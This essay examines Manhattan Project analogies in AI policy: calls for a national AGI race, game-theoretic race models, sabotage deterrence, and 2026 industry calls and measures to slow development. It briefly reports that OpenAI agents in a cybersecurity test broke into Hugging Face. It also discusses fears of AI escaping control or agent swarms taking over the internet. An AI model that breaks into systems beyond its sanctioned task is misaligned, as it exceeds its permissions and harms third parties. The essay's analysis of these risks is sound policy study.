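In March 2023 a group of technologists asked AI developers to pause for six months. The Spectator's *Elon Musk is wrong to call for a pause* (2023) cited the Einstein letter in reply, repeating the common mistake that Einstein had urged Roosevelt to begin work on atomic weapons. The writer argued that if responsible people stop, others with fewer qualms "will soon race to fill the gap", but also dismissed human-level AI as science fiction, which weakened the case for racing. From 2024, people who thought superintelligence was close began to call for a new Manhattan Project.

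### Who has asked for what

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, published a series of essays, *Situational Awareness*, in June 2024. In *IV. The Project*, he predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would be running a project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that can do the intellectual work people do) and, soon afterwards, superintelligence. He expected the leading companies to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to spend trillions of dollars on chips and electricity, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site.

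His model was the early history of the bomb. In his account, Szilárd foresaw it, officials were slow and gave Fermi only $6,000, and the government acted once most scientists thought a bomb was close. In fact, most scientists never knew this. In secret, a handful of British and American physicists persuaded Vannevar Bush, and Bush persuaded Roosevelt.

Aschenbrenner called his main claim a forecast, though he also called the project "the only sane" option. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply on an online forum, objects that such a forecast helps create the race it describes. This objection is fair because officials who believe a race is inevitable have a reason to start one.

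The first official proposal came that November. The top recommendation of the 32 in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was that Congress set up and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The commission advises Congress on China, and all 12 members approved the report. They wanted long-term government contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and they wanted the defence secretary to give AI equipment a "DX" rating, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders first. They defined AGI as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, so they were in effect asking for superintelligence. According to Digital Watch's *Congressional panel pushes for AI investment to counter China*, they gave no specific funding plans.

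In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, visited Oak Ridge, where the wartime project had separated uranium. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Energy Secretary focuses on American leadership during ORNL visit* reports that he called for a "Manhattan Project 2". He said it was critical that the United States "wins this race", but he announced a much smaller effort. According to WPLN's *We're at the start of Manhattan Project 2*, his department would promote nuclear energy at Oak Ridge, mainly to power AI. He also attended an event where government scientists tried models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

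President Trump made the comparison official on 24 November 2025, when he launched the Genesis Mission. The White House's *Executive Order 14363* (2025) calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". It tells the Department of Energy to combine its supercomputers and scientific data in one platform, train AI models on the data, and use AI agents to run experiments. The department had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges, in fields such as fusion and biotechnology, and 270 days to try to show the platform working on one of them. All of this depended on funding from Congress. McKenzie (2025) reports that the department aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. The order describes AI as a race, but it sets up a science programme and never mentions AGI or superintelligence.

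Trump gave a brief version of the argument in September 2026, when a reporter at a golf tournament in Ireland asked him whether the AI industry should slow down. Republic World's *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* reports that he said the United States was ahead of China and "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins". He did not propose a programme or mention the atomic bomb.

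Of these five, only the commission recommended that the government race to AGI. Each of the other four used the Manhattan Project's prestige to promote something smaller, predicted a race, or said only that America should win one.

### The argument for racing

Aschenbrenner sets out the fullest argument in another of his essays, *The Free World Must Prevail*. It has four premises:

1. China is racing to superintelligence, or soon will be.
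2. Whoever gets there first will have a decisive advantage.
3. A lead would give the United States time to make superintelligence safe.
4. If the United States held back, China would not.

The third premise separates this argument from the wartime one. Aschenbrenner thinks that superintelligence might escape human control, and that only a country with a comfortable lead could slow down to prevent this without being overtaken. In 1942, by contrast, nobody thought that finishing the bomb early would make it less likely to ignite the atmosphere.

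### Is China racing?

In 2024, Aschenbrenner wrote that China would make an extraordinary effort to build superintelligence "if and when" its leaders recognized the importance of AGI, and that the United States should plan on this. He did not claim that the effort had already begun. His evidence was about what China could do. It could make adequate AI chips, at perhaps two or three times the American cost for the same performance. In ten years it had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. It could also steal algorithms from American companies, which guarded them badly.

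These are good reasons to think that China could compete, though it may choose not to. American analysts were right that the Soviet Union could build hundreds of long-range missiles by 1961, but it chose to build about four.

The commission's evidence has the same weakness. The introduction to its report lists AI among the industries that China wants to dominate, along with batteries, aviation and robotics. China could have such an industrial policy without any crash programme for AGI. A journalist writing in The Obsolete Newsletter called the evidence for the recommendation "threadbare".

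China's published policy also focuses mostly on using AI. The "AI Plus" guidelines that its State Council issued in August 2025 are mainly about spreading AI through industry, science and public services. Some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, do aim for AGI, and Chinese models are close behind American ones. The gap was wider in 2024, when Aschenbrenner noted that a Chinese model about as good as OpenAI's GPT-4 had appeared more than a year after it. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that America and its allies were still in a strong position, but that China might catch up with or even overtake them by 2028 if they made it easier.

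The rival is real, unlike the German bomb programme that the Allies feared, but the evidence for a government sprint is much weaker. Public documents can't rule out a secret one. Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, thought that a secret national AGI project would at least have started persistent rumours, because AI research was so open. Companies publish less now, but a sprint would also need enormous data centres and power supplies, which are hard to hide from satellites.

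American companies also race one another and would keep racing if China stopped, so beating China can't be the only reason they move fast.

### How decisive would a lead be?

Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to argue that a technological lead can be decisive. An American-led coalition, with technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's, won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 31 tanks and destroying more than 3,000. He expects superintelligent AI to fit a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive. He thinks a country with that lead could even defeat a nuclear power, for example by using better sensors to find its submarines and swarms of tiny drones to disable its missiles.

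People who call an advantage "decisive" don't always mean the same thing. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as one sufficient for "complete world domination", while Dario Amodei of Anthropic has written of "robust military superiority". *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) also distinguishes AI weapons that might let a country dominate others while leaving nuclear deterrence intact from those that might create a "strategic monopoly" by overturning it. If coming second meant only military inferiority, a country could still deter an attack and try to catch up, so it would have less reason to take extreme risks to come first.

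The United States was the only country with the bomb for four years, but in that time it could not make the Soviet Union accept inspections or stop it from building its own. As Herbert York pointed out about the hydrogen bomb, a large stockpile also takes years to build after a first test. Aschenbrenner would answer that superintelligence could shorten those years by designing and running the factories. He may be right, but his argument then depends on how quickly AI can turn designs into working weapons, and his Gulf War example provides no evidence about that.

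### Would a lead buy safety?

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner argues that a two-year lead would let the United States stop for six months at a dangerous moment and still finish first. If the lead were only two months, any pause would risk losing it.

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built a mathematical model that can test this. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own safe AI at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe AI at 1 − e, where e is its enmity toward rivals. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

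Suppose there are two teams, both know both capabilities, and the leader is ahead by d. The leader chooses safety s. The follower can accept defeat, which is worth s(1 − e) to it. Or it can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below s − d. It would then win and succeed with about that probability, so overtaking is worth about s − d. The follower will overtake if

s − d > s(1 − e)

which simplifies to s > d/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing the race, so it chooses

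s = d/e

or 1 if d is greater than e. This is the result that Armstrong and colleagues give.

When d is 0.2 and e is 1, the leader's safety is 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If e falls to 0.4 and the lead stays the same, the leader's safety rises to 0.5. The follower then sets its own safety at 0.3, which brings it level with the leader, so the leader would lose if it became any safer.

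On this model, Aschenbrenner is right that a longer lead allows more safety. Doubling the lead d doubles the safety level s, until s reaches 1. But halving the enmity e has the same effect. The enmity in the formula is the follower's, because the follower decides whether to overtake, so the leader can choose more safety if the follower expects to live tolerably well after losing. Aschenbrenner would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would offer it a share of the benefits, but only once the United States had clearly won. The model gives a reason to make a believable offer much earlier.

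A Manhattan Project for AI could make the leader less safe. If China responded by speeding up just as much, d would stay the same. If the project raised d from 0.2 to 0.3 but frightened China enough to raise e from 0.4 to 0.8, the leader's safety would fall from 0.5 to 0.375.

The model does support one good argument for a national project, which is that merging teams reduces the number of competitors. When every team's capability is public, adding teams usually narrows the gap between the top two. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and e is 1, the chance of disaster is 67 per cent with two teams and 83 per cent with five.

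The lead needed for safety also depends on how much safety measures reduce capability. In the model, each unit of safety reduces capability by one unit. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that real safety measures would affect the race too little to matter. If each unit of safety reduced capability by only k units, the same steps would give s = d/(ke). With k at 0.1, a lead of 0.2 would be enough for complete safety even at the highest enmity. A long lead is therefore most needed if making superintelligence safe means stopping for months, as Aschenbrenner expects.

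### When knowing more makes a race worse

Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams can be more dangerous when they know more. They compared teams that know nobody's capability, teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. Capabilities lie between 0 and μ, and a higher μ means that skill matters more and cutting corners matters less. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

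| What each team knows | e = 1, μ = 2 | e = 0.4, μ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own | 33% | 81% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

In both columns, the risk is lowest when neither team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that doesn't know who is ahead gains only a small chance of overtaking by cutting its safety, and if it was going to win anyway, the cut raises the risk of disaster. When both teams know both capabilities, a leader with a close follower has to cut its safety to stay ahead. In the second column, knowing both capabilities is safer than knowing only one's own, because a team that knows only that it is weak takes large risks in case its rival is stronger.

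This does not necessarily conflict with Haydn Belfield's advice to check whether one is really in a race. The model assumes that every team is racing, and the danger comes from learning how close the others are, whereas Belfield wants governments to find out whether anyone else is racing at all. A leader that discovers it has no competitor, or that its competitor is very far behind, can choose complete safety.

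The advice is riskier when the rival turns out to be real and close, because a government that learns this has more reason to cut corners, and so does its rival if it learns the same. Public rankings that show Chinese models close behind American ones may have this effect. They are more useful to someone who feared that China was ahead than to someone who assumed it was years behind.

### Would China hold back?

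Aschenbrenner calls a safety treaty "fanciful" because the incentive to cheat would be too strong. The arms reductions of the 1980s left each superpower with thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by secretly building more. But if a few months' lead in AI were decisive, a country that secretly broke a treaty might win outright before anyone could respond.

He would rather win first and then negotiate, which he says is how the United States limited the spread of nuclear weapons. The record only partly supports him. The United States had its greatest nuclear lead in 1946, when it offered the Soviet Union a deal but failed to get one. The Non-Proliferation Treaty did trade peaceful technology for restraint, as he proposes, but by then the Soviet Union had a large arsenal, and the countries that gave up weapons under the treaty did not include America's main rival.

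Levin and Maas expect a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whether or not the other stops. Some critics of racing reply that this leaves out the danger of losing control. Suppose a country that races alone gets 1 if it keeps control of superintelligence and 0 if it doesn't, while mutual restraint is worth R to each side. If a country knows the other has stopped, racing is worthwhile only if its chance of keeping control is greater than R. If R is 0.7, a government that puts that chance at 60 per cent would prefer to stop too.

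If both governments saw it that way, each would mainly need proof that the other had stopped, which inspections might provide. If either was confident of keeping control, it would also need to fear some penalty for racing. The history of the bomb can't show which case applies to China. Stalin probably would not have stopped, but the United States never made him the offer that Stimson suggested in 1945, or the one that Fermi and Rabi suggested in 1949.

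The same critics worry about what the winner would do at home, since a government with sole control of superintelligence might no longer need its voters' consent. Aschenbrenner shares this fear about dictators. In the United States, he trusts the courts, the Constitution and soldiers' duty to refuse illegal orders, which have long restrained the government. He thinks the realistic alternative, giving the same power to the heads of a few companies, is worse. His argument is stronger against leaving superintelligence to private companies than against delaying it.

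### Would rivals sabotage the project?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI. They want the United States to compete in AI but oppose a government race to superintelligence. In *The problem with a Manhattan Project for AGI*, Nusca (2025) describes the paper as a warning against what the commission had proposed.

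Hendrycks and colleagues argue that if one country tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would try to stop it, because they would be in danger whether it succeeded or lost control of the AI. The rivals would start with cyberattacks to sabotage the training of its models and might eventually bomb its data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers, and that it could keep the peace if governments made clear what they would attack, built data centres far from cities and let rivals see what happens inside them.

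The argument that rivals would sabotage a national AI project is partly plausible. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that a project using today's supply chains could build Chinese sabotage tools into its data centres, because so many parts come from abroad. The Allies also sabotaged Germany's heavy water supply. But the nuclear examples Hendrycks and colleagues give are of attacks that never happened. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested a preventive nuclear war against the Soviet Union, and American officials considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Stalin's spies inside the Manhattan Project copied its work and did not sabotage it. The Soviet Union was then an ally fighting for its survival, so that case is weak evidence of how a rival would behave in peacetime.

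Aschenbrenner also expects attempts at sabotage, and considers them a reason for a government project because he thinks only a government could protect the data centres. Another possible reply is that the threat might not be believable, since China would have to know that an American project was about to succeed and then risk war with a nuclear power to stop it. Opening data centres to rivals would make it easier to know when a project was close to success, but it would also tell both sides exactly how close the race was. The model of Armstrong and colleagues suggests that this could make them less careful. Their model leaves out sabotage, though, and the side in the lead might slow down if it feared an attack.

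Neither reply solves the main problem for advocates of a race, which is that the more decisive they say superintelligence will be, the more reason they give a rival to attack before it is finished.

### Companies already spend more

Levin and Maas wrote in 2020 that a Manhattan Project for AI would be beyond the means of private companies. If it took 0.4 per cent of GDP, as the wartime project did at its peak, it would have cost about $80 billion a year, and no AI laboratory then had even a few billion. They also argued that money helps only once researchers know roughly what to build. Even if the United States had spent 40 per cent of its GDP on nuclear physics in 1932, it would probably not have had a bomb by 1935.

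By 2025 the same share of GDP was about $122 billion, according to *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025). Berg and Ho projected from the chipmaker Nvidia's sales that spending on new AI hardware in the United States would average about $230 billion a year, nearly twice as much, even without a national project. The total capital spending of the largest technology companies is higher still, at several hundred billion dollars in 2026, or more than 1 per cent of GDP.

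Not all of this spending is for AI. It also covers warehouses and ordinary cloud computing, some of it is abroad, and many of the AI chips will serve customers instead of training new models. But even if only half of the total were for AI, the companies would be spending a larger share of GDP on AI than the Manhattan Project used at its peak.

The government could still speed up AI development by pooling the companies' computers. Berg and Ho estimated in July 2025 that a national project could train a model with 10,000 times the computing used to train GPT-4 by the end of 2027, about two years ahead of the trend. They thought that pooling alone would gain about a year. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests that the president might be able to force companies to take part under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel firms to accept defence contracts.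 Without pooling, the government would mostly be paying for chips that the companies were going to buy anyway.

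## Calls to slow AI that cite the bomb, 2022–2026

Haydn Belfield used the history of the Manhattan Project to warn against a similar project for AI, two years before Aschenbrenner predicted one. In *Are you really in a race?*, he imagined AI researchers becoming convinced that a dangerous opponent, most likely China, had more than a 10 per cent chance of reaching AGI first. They would then campaign for a sprint costing about $84 billion a year, or 0.4 per cent of American GDP. If the opponent turned out not to be racing, they would have sped up a dangerous technology unnecessarily.

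He was worried partly by how familiar the people at RAND seemed. People he knew who worked on AI risk told him that, like Ellsberg in the 1950s, they saw no point in a pension and would do the work unpaid.

### Belfield's advice

Belfield's main advice is to be highly confident that a rival is sprinting before supporting a sprint. He suggests tracking where computing power is, how much governments spend, and whether leading researchers have stopped publishing.

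The history of the bomb suggests that silence from researchers is weak evidence of a secret programme. Soviet physicists who noticed American physicists' silence in 1940 concluded that the United States was working on a bomb, but Roosevelt did not approve a bomb programme until October 1941 at the earliest. The silence showed only that they thought the subject was sensitive. Large data centres are better evidence, as Oak Ridge would have been, but they become visible only after the rush to build advanced AI has begun.

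He also advises caution when somebody insists on secrecy, though he accepts that it can keep dangerous knowledge from opponents. People who fear losing their clearances, and their careers with them, are less likely to question what officials tell them, and access to secrets is flattering. This would have been good advice at RAND in 1958, but it would not have been enough to stop the missile build-up, which continued after the government had publicly said there was no gap.

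A reader named Rohin objected to Belfield's advice that scientists should not give up their power. Rohin thought the atomic scientists had used their power very effectively, but for the wrong goal. Belfield replied that scientists should not join a campaign for a sprint just because it seems inevitable and supporters might have some influence over it, and that they can leave if the race turns out not to exist. He thought AI researchers had already slowed American work on autonomous weapons by opposing it.

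Belfield had a government sprint in mind, and his first piece of advice, to check whether others are racing, is less useful inside the AI industry. People at the leading American AI companies already know that the others are racing and need to work out whether it makes sense to join them.

### When the winner may lose too

Katja Grace, who studied Szilárd's secrecy for MIRI, asks on her blog, worldspiritsockpuppet, whether AI development is an arms race, though she doesn't mention the bomb. She accepts that people are building AI as fast as they can, but thinks this is an arms race only if going fast is the best selfish strategy, which she doubts. She compares AI developers to chess champions playing hard at an event where all the prizes are for checkers.

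She also compares AI to the Trojan horse. In her version, several cities are dragging wooden horses through their gates, each determined to be first, and nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or enemy soldiers. Seeing another city pull one in is not enough reason to do the same. Grace thinks this matters because people use the race to justify putting others at great risk and giving up on coordination.

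A simple calculation shows when she would be right. Suppose a developer values its own safe AI at 1, a rival's safe AI at w, and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. The rival is already racing. If the developer races too, each is equally likely to win, and the winner's AI is safe with probability a. If the developer holds back, the rival wins, but with nobody close behind it can take more care, so its AI is safe with probability b. Racing is worth a(1 + w)/2 and holding back is worth bw. Holding back is therefore better if

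b/a > (1 + w)/(2w)

If w is 0.8, holding back makes sense only if b is more than 12.5 per cent higher than a. If w is 0.5, b has to be more than 50 per cent higher, so holding back would have to raise the chance of safety from, for example, 40 per cent to above 60. If w is 0.2, b has to be more than three times a. If w is 0, holding back is never justified.

Grace's argument is therefore strongest when rivals could accept each other's success, which is probably truer of two American companies than of the US and Chinese governments. It also depends on the rival using its lead to be careful, which it may not do if a third developer is close behind.

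In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, the columnist Kluth writes that AI is less like the prisoner's dilemma than like Chicken, another game that Cold War strategists used. In Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who knows that the other will not swerve does best by swerving, because that prevents the crash. But a developer that stops building AI is still exposed to any disaster the others cause. Stopping alone helps only if it makes the others more careful or persuades them to stop too.

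### What if everyone arrives together?

The computer scientist Boaz Barak drew a different conclusion from the history of the bomb. He argues that most of the Manhattan Project's spending went toward speed, and that after the war many countries could build a bomb for much less. Without the project, he thinks, the bomb would have come several years later, but several countries would then probably have built it at about the same time. A pause in AI could have the same effect, often called an overhang, because chips and methods would keep improving and several countries or companies could reach the same capabilities together when the pause ended. Barak does not claim to know whether this would be better or worse than having one leader.

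The historical part of his argument is plausible, because Stalin began to spend heavily on a bomb only after Hiroshima, and without an American bomb other governments might have kept waiting. It is also uncertain, because one of them might still have built a bomb well before the others.

An overhang would probably be more dangerous with AI than with the bomb. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, developers cut back on safety when the race is close, which can lead to disaster for everyone. The comparable accident with the bomb was igniting the atmosphere, which physicists in 1942 could rule out however close the race was.

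Delay can also change who makes the decisions. Belfield thinks the prospects for international control might have been much better if nobody had built a bomb until after Stalin died in March 1953. Nobody in 1945 could have planned on the timing of his death, and supporters of an AI pause need a better reason than luck to expect that the extra time will help.

### The resignations of 2026

By September 2026, according to War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, people had come to favor the bomb over at least fifty other comparisons for AI. But most people at AI companies who called for a slowdown that year did so because of what their own systems were doing.

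In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said the break-in had forced the company to pause its training. Employees of several companies signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, said that survival depended on coordinating to slow down. He compared the coming explosion in AI capabilities to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction", drawing on the physics of the bomb but not on its history.

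Anthropic also temporarily slowed some of its work. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that this was a good first step, but that the whole industry needed predictable pacing that others could verify.

Jacob Coxon, who trained new models at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September. He had moved there from OpenAI earlier that year because Anthropic had a reputation for caring more about safety. Philbrick (2026) quotes him as saying that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". In those remarks he describes a race but does not mention the bomb. Unlike Rotblat, who left Los Alamos when he learned that Germany was not racing and gave his reasons publicly only forty years later, Coxon left because the race was real and immediately said so.

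On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), urging safety-minded staff to leave too. He went further than Belfield, who advised leaving if there turned out to be no race.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, defends the opposite strategy, in which careful people gather at a careful company. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices made them choose it, and he writes that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. The commentator TheZvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this but doubts that the benefit outweighs the harm, because Anthropic has to stay near the front for it to work well, and that speeds up everyone else.

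Leaving slows a project only if the project still needs the people who leave. By 1945, the bomb project no longer needed the Chicago scientists. AI researchers may also be losing their power to slow AI development by leaving. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic's model Claude already writes more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's systems. If only the most careful people leave, those who remain may also take more risks.

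### Why the others stay

In *Why would anyone build it?*, Tallarita (2026) asks why people who think superintelligence might destroy civilisation keep building it. He turned to Richard Rhodes's history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* to learn why the physicists had kept working on the bomb, and their reasons sounded "eerily similar" to those he hears from AI developers. He concludes that if superintelligence is feasible, it is extremely likely to be built, and for some of the same reasons.

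The events of 1944 and 1945 partly support him, since almost all the physicists kept working on the bomb after the German threat had gone. If AI developers are like those physicists, reassuring news about China might not stop them either.

But the physicists Tallarita names, among them Teller, Szilárd and Fermi, all worked on the bomb, so we can't learn from them how often people with the same reasons refuse. Their reasons also weren't enough to build the bomb without a government at war that would pay for it. In this respect, his conclusion may apply better to AI than to the bomb, because the people who run AI companies can act on their reasons with money they have raised themselves.

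A Common Dreams commentator argues that the Manhattan Project shows how much influence, and therefore responsibility, scientists have. Tallarita's conclusion is compatible with this. If developers act on their reasons for building superintelligence, changing those reasons could change what they do.

### Amodei's case for slowing down

Dario Amodei recommends Rhodes's book to his staff and has compared himself to Szilárd, according to Minval Politika's *Проблема аналогии между ядерным оружием и ИИ*, a Russian version of a *Foreign Affairs* essay. But when Amodei (2026) called for a slowdown that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, neither of his two main reasons came from the history of the bomb.

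His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. His other reason was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents, more capable but no better behaved, could take over the entire internet.

Amodei thought the 2023 call for a pause had made little sense because nobody could have used the time well. That year's models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how a dangerous one would behave. He believed researchers could learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He wanted companies to let independent evaluators work inside them with nearly the same access as employees. He also wanted democratic countries to coordinate on safety standards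 and the pace of development, after which the United States would seek an agreement with China.

The nuclear precedent he did use was arms control. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, he offered SALT, the American–Soviet talks that produced the 1972 missile limits, as a model for a speed limit on AI self-improvement. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reports that Anthropic had earlier pointed to agreements on intermediate-range missiles as a loose model for a global slowdown.

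The New Indian Express objects that satellites could count missiles, but nobody can see from outside whether a data centre is training a new model or answering users' questions. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda (2026), who works on nuclear policy, advises starting technical work on verification now, even if a deal seems unlikely. The nuclear record supports him, since the 1972 arms limits relied on satellites that both sides already had.

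Most references to the bomb itself come from commentators. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, likened the companies' dispute with governments to "Oppenheimer vs Truman". Another commentator, in Common Dreams (2026), complained that President Trump had treated the Manhattan Project as a programme to copy instead of a warning.

### A control rod for AI

In his November essay Amodei proposed a law that would, among other things, stop AI from building its successors without human involvement. Freedom Bunker reports that he wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, and that he compares this wait to a control rod in a reactor.

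The comparison is slightly off. A control rod absorbs neutrons and so lowers k, the number of further fissions that each fission causes. A waiting period leaves k alone and makes each round take longer. If a round takes T days, growth after t days is

k^(t/T)

so a longer T slows the growth but does not stop it. Suppose each new model takes 120 days to help produce the next. Waiting 14 days would slow the growth rate by about 10 per cent, and waiting 60 to 90 days would slow it by 33 to 43 per cent. The true effect would be smaller, because older models could go on working in the meantime.

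A closer parallel is the few neutrons that emerge seconds after fission, which the Carnegie group saw in 1939. They lengthen the average round of the chain reaction enough for a reactor's operators to react in time. Amodei similarly wants the wait to give people time to study a new model before it helps build another.

### What Anthropic's delay would achieve

On 30 November Amodei also announced what Anthropic would do without waiting for a law:

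- It put off pretraining its next model, the first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety.
- It stopped the general release of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse.
- For 14 days after training a model that advanced the frontier, it would not use that model to make future ones more capable. Work on safety and security was exempt.

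Amodei said no incident prompted the delay. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he called the six-week delay substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese companies.

*Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by much less, a median of 2 to 3 days.

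Both assessments can be right, because Amodei was measuring how far the delay set Anthropic back, while the forecasters were measuring how much time it gained for the world. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead, but a gain of 2 to 3 days is only 5 to 7 per cent of six weeks. Other companies carried on, and so did Anthropic's smaller-scale research, which may let it make up some of the time later. At 2 to 3 days per delay, gaining one of the extra years Amodei wanted would take more than a hundred such delays. If every leading developer had stopped for the same six weeks, the gain could have been far larger.

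Outsiders also have trouble checking that the delay happened. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when training begins. The company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, filed on 26 October. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so some delay probably happened. But a rival willing to match it would have had to rely on Anthropic's word. Embedded evaluators could help, though TheZvi writes that the companies have not given them all the access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

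### Would rivals match restraint?

Amodei rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. TheZvi asks whether he would want a pause that every relevant party joined. Such a pause would address his worry about authoritarian states, but not his other two reasons, that AI has great benefits and that he believes it can be safe. If those two reasons are enough for him to oppose even that pause, China's behaviour is not the real obstacle.

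The response to his September essay suggests that rivals will match promises and inspections more readily than they will slow down. Altman agreed within an hour, and Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon backed him. OpenAI also promised to let in independent evaluators. But Google released four new frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker.

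China's response was hostile. Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, as describing the plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. The charge had some basis, since Amodei wanted to slow down while tightening chip export controls so that China could not catch up. The Soviet Union made much the same objection to the Baruch Plan in 1946. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will never accept a deal that makes it permanently second, and that the United States should therefore threaten to restrict trade to get an agreement that binds both sides.

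Researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute modelled a race in which the leader would pause but the follower would use the pause to sprint ahead, according to The New Indian Express. They found that this situation ends when the follower becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. Falcucci, in *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, similarly recommends talking more about dangers that both countries face and less about the threat from China. Sharing evidence about incidents such as the Hugging Face attack might therefore do more for a mutual slowdown than export controls. Amodei credits the White House with steps towards a hotline with China for reporting such incidents.

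Official proposals have so far left out at least one of the parties that would have to hold back. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would outlaw superintelligence in the United States and pause advanced AI development there. The bill has not become law, and if it did, it would solve the problem among American companies but could not bind China.

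On 9 November six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that the Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Two weeks later António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called for a global framework within a year, but no government is obliged to comply.

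### The cryptography request

The closest recent parallel to the publication moratorium of 1939 is a request from the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the American government. In early December 2026 The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The agency also wanted them to limit further work to a small team that would coordinate with it. The companies had reported to the government weaknesses in cryptography that their models had helped to find.

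In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (5 December 2026), the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause, and they said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

| | Spring 1939 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
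| **Who asked** | Refugee physicists with no official standing | An American government agency |
| **What they wanted** | Continue the research but withhold the results | Pause the research and restrict further work |
| **Who held the results** | Laboratories in Paris and New York | OpenAI and Anthropic |
| **What happened** | Paris refused, and both published | The companies restricted access but announced no pause |

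The NSA asked for a pause, but the companies publicly agreed to something closer to Szilárd's plan of continuing the research and withholding the results. This was easier to arrange than in 1939 because two companies in one country had the findings. They also had a government to deal with, whereas in 1940 the American government left secrecy to the scientists.

In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. She argues that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay within one country or a few companies. Several physicists thought of a chain reaction at almost the same time in 1939, and the leading American AI companies are also close together. If other developers' models can find the same weaknesses, secrecy may delay them by only months, about as long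 as silence in Paris and New York might have delayed others in 1939.

A delay of months could still be valuable if people use it to replace the weak codes. This is a better reason for delay than Szilárd had, because no amount of warning could have protected a city from an atomic bomb. But the people who maintain those codes need to know what is wrong with them. In the 1940s American secrecy left British researchers mistaken about graphite for longer than necessary, and too much secrecy about cryptography could likewise leave banks and software companies exposed.

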